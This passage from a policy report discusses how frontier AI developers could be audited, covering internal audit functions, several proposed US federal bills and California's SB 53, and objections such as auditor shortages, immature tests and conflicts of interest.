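Financial accounts cover a year that has ended, but a developer may change its model a few days after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

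### Internal audit at AI developers

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose something banks and listed companies already have: a department that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. It could examine three things:

- **Models.** Auditors check whether dangerous-capability tests are valid and whether filters block harmful outputs. The results go out of date quickly as new jailbreaks appear, and the work needs scarce specialists.
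- **Surrounding systems.** These include access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents. Auditors can test them in the live product, and many ordinary IT audit skills apply.
- **Governance.** Auditors check who can approve a release or override a safety rule. These arrangements change slowly and are the cheapest to audit.

Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Internal auditors, who are there all year and are supposed to have unrestricted access, could follow how staff use a model before its release or check whether managers quietly skipped a required test. Regular checks of live logs might have uncovered the gap in Anthropic's filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. External auditors could do some of this at AAL-3, but that level is not yet available.

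Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent on the company that employs them to provide credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive material each one needs to see. This reduces the risk of leaks, but an outsider who sees only what the head of audit selects has limited independence.

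### The main US proposals

None of the federal proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. California already has a law on advanced AI, SB 53, passed in 2025.

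| Proposal | Who evaluates | Is a licence needed? | Who pays? | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for evaluators | The developer hires the evaluator | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model if a catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for each advanced model before release | Not reported | The government can refuse approval |
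| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside the companies | No licensing scheme reported, but models must meet government standards | Presumably the government | Commerce can block release |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | No | The developer may pay | The government must convince a court that a catastrophe is imminent |
| California's SB 53 | Outsiders, if the developer chooses to use them | No | The developer, if it hires any | The state cannot block release on this ground |

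The FRONTIER entries rely partly on the version that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November and that the full text would follow. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's controls were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard with no numerical limit.

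An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Renewing a restriction would require a new finding. The summary lists no specific consequence for a finding that the risk is too high but not imminent, so a company might be able to keep selling a model after an evaluator concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits.

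MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, would avoid that gap by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three. Under it, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before public release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days. At that pace, companies would release about five before those measures took effect.

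Anthropic's draft, much like the July FRONTIER bill, defines dangerous harm as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under both, evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The main difference is that the government would then have to go to court to block the model under Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. After a backlash from safety advocates, it promised to rewrite part of the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

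California's SB 53, as passed, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require an audit. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California wants compulsory audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The July FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from adding such requirements. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's choices could matter even if Congress acts.

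The White House may move faster than either. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Objections to compulsory audits

There may not be enough qualified auditors, especially if a strict conflict-of-interest rule excludes the many experts who hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under supervision. They also want an accreditation programme and teams drawn from several organisations. Money is less of an obstacle, because a $1 million audit is 0.01% of the $10 billion in spending that would bring a developer into FRONTIER's top tier. But experienced people take years to train, and if a law came into force quickly, weak auditors could fill the gap.

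The tests are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including third-party audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in FRONTIER's approach, which licenses evaluators without writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, adds that evaluators could compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. This is a good reply for failures that happen often enough to reveal a bad evaluator, but it is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a poor evaluator could keep a clean record for years.

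Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the results, but Brundage and colleagues consider that rule insufficient, since an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They want auditors to be paid in ways that do not depend on the company, and to be supervised by a body like the one that oversees US accounting firms. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and loss of a licence to an office the bill creates in a single line. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This matters because an employee may be the only one who knows that the company has misled its auditor.

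Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE draft, would not depend on the companies for business, but they might face political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about their independence. Many supporters of private audits also have interests of their own. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work if audits became compulsory co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

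Audits could also slow releases. With a major model released every 110 days, a three-week audit would take up about a fifth of the interval, and an AAL-2 audit lasting several months could outlast it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release separately, and monitor the live product automatically. This would shorten the wait for most releases, but developers would still have to wait under MONITOR, which makes approval a condition of release, and those that failed review would wait longer. Supporters of approval would accept that delay because the review is meant to stop dangerous releases.
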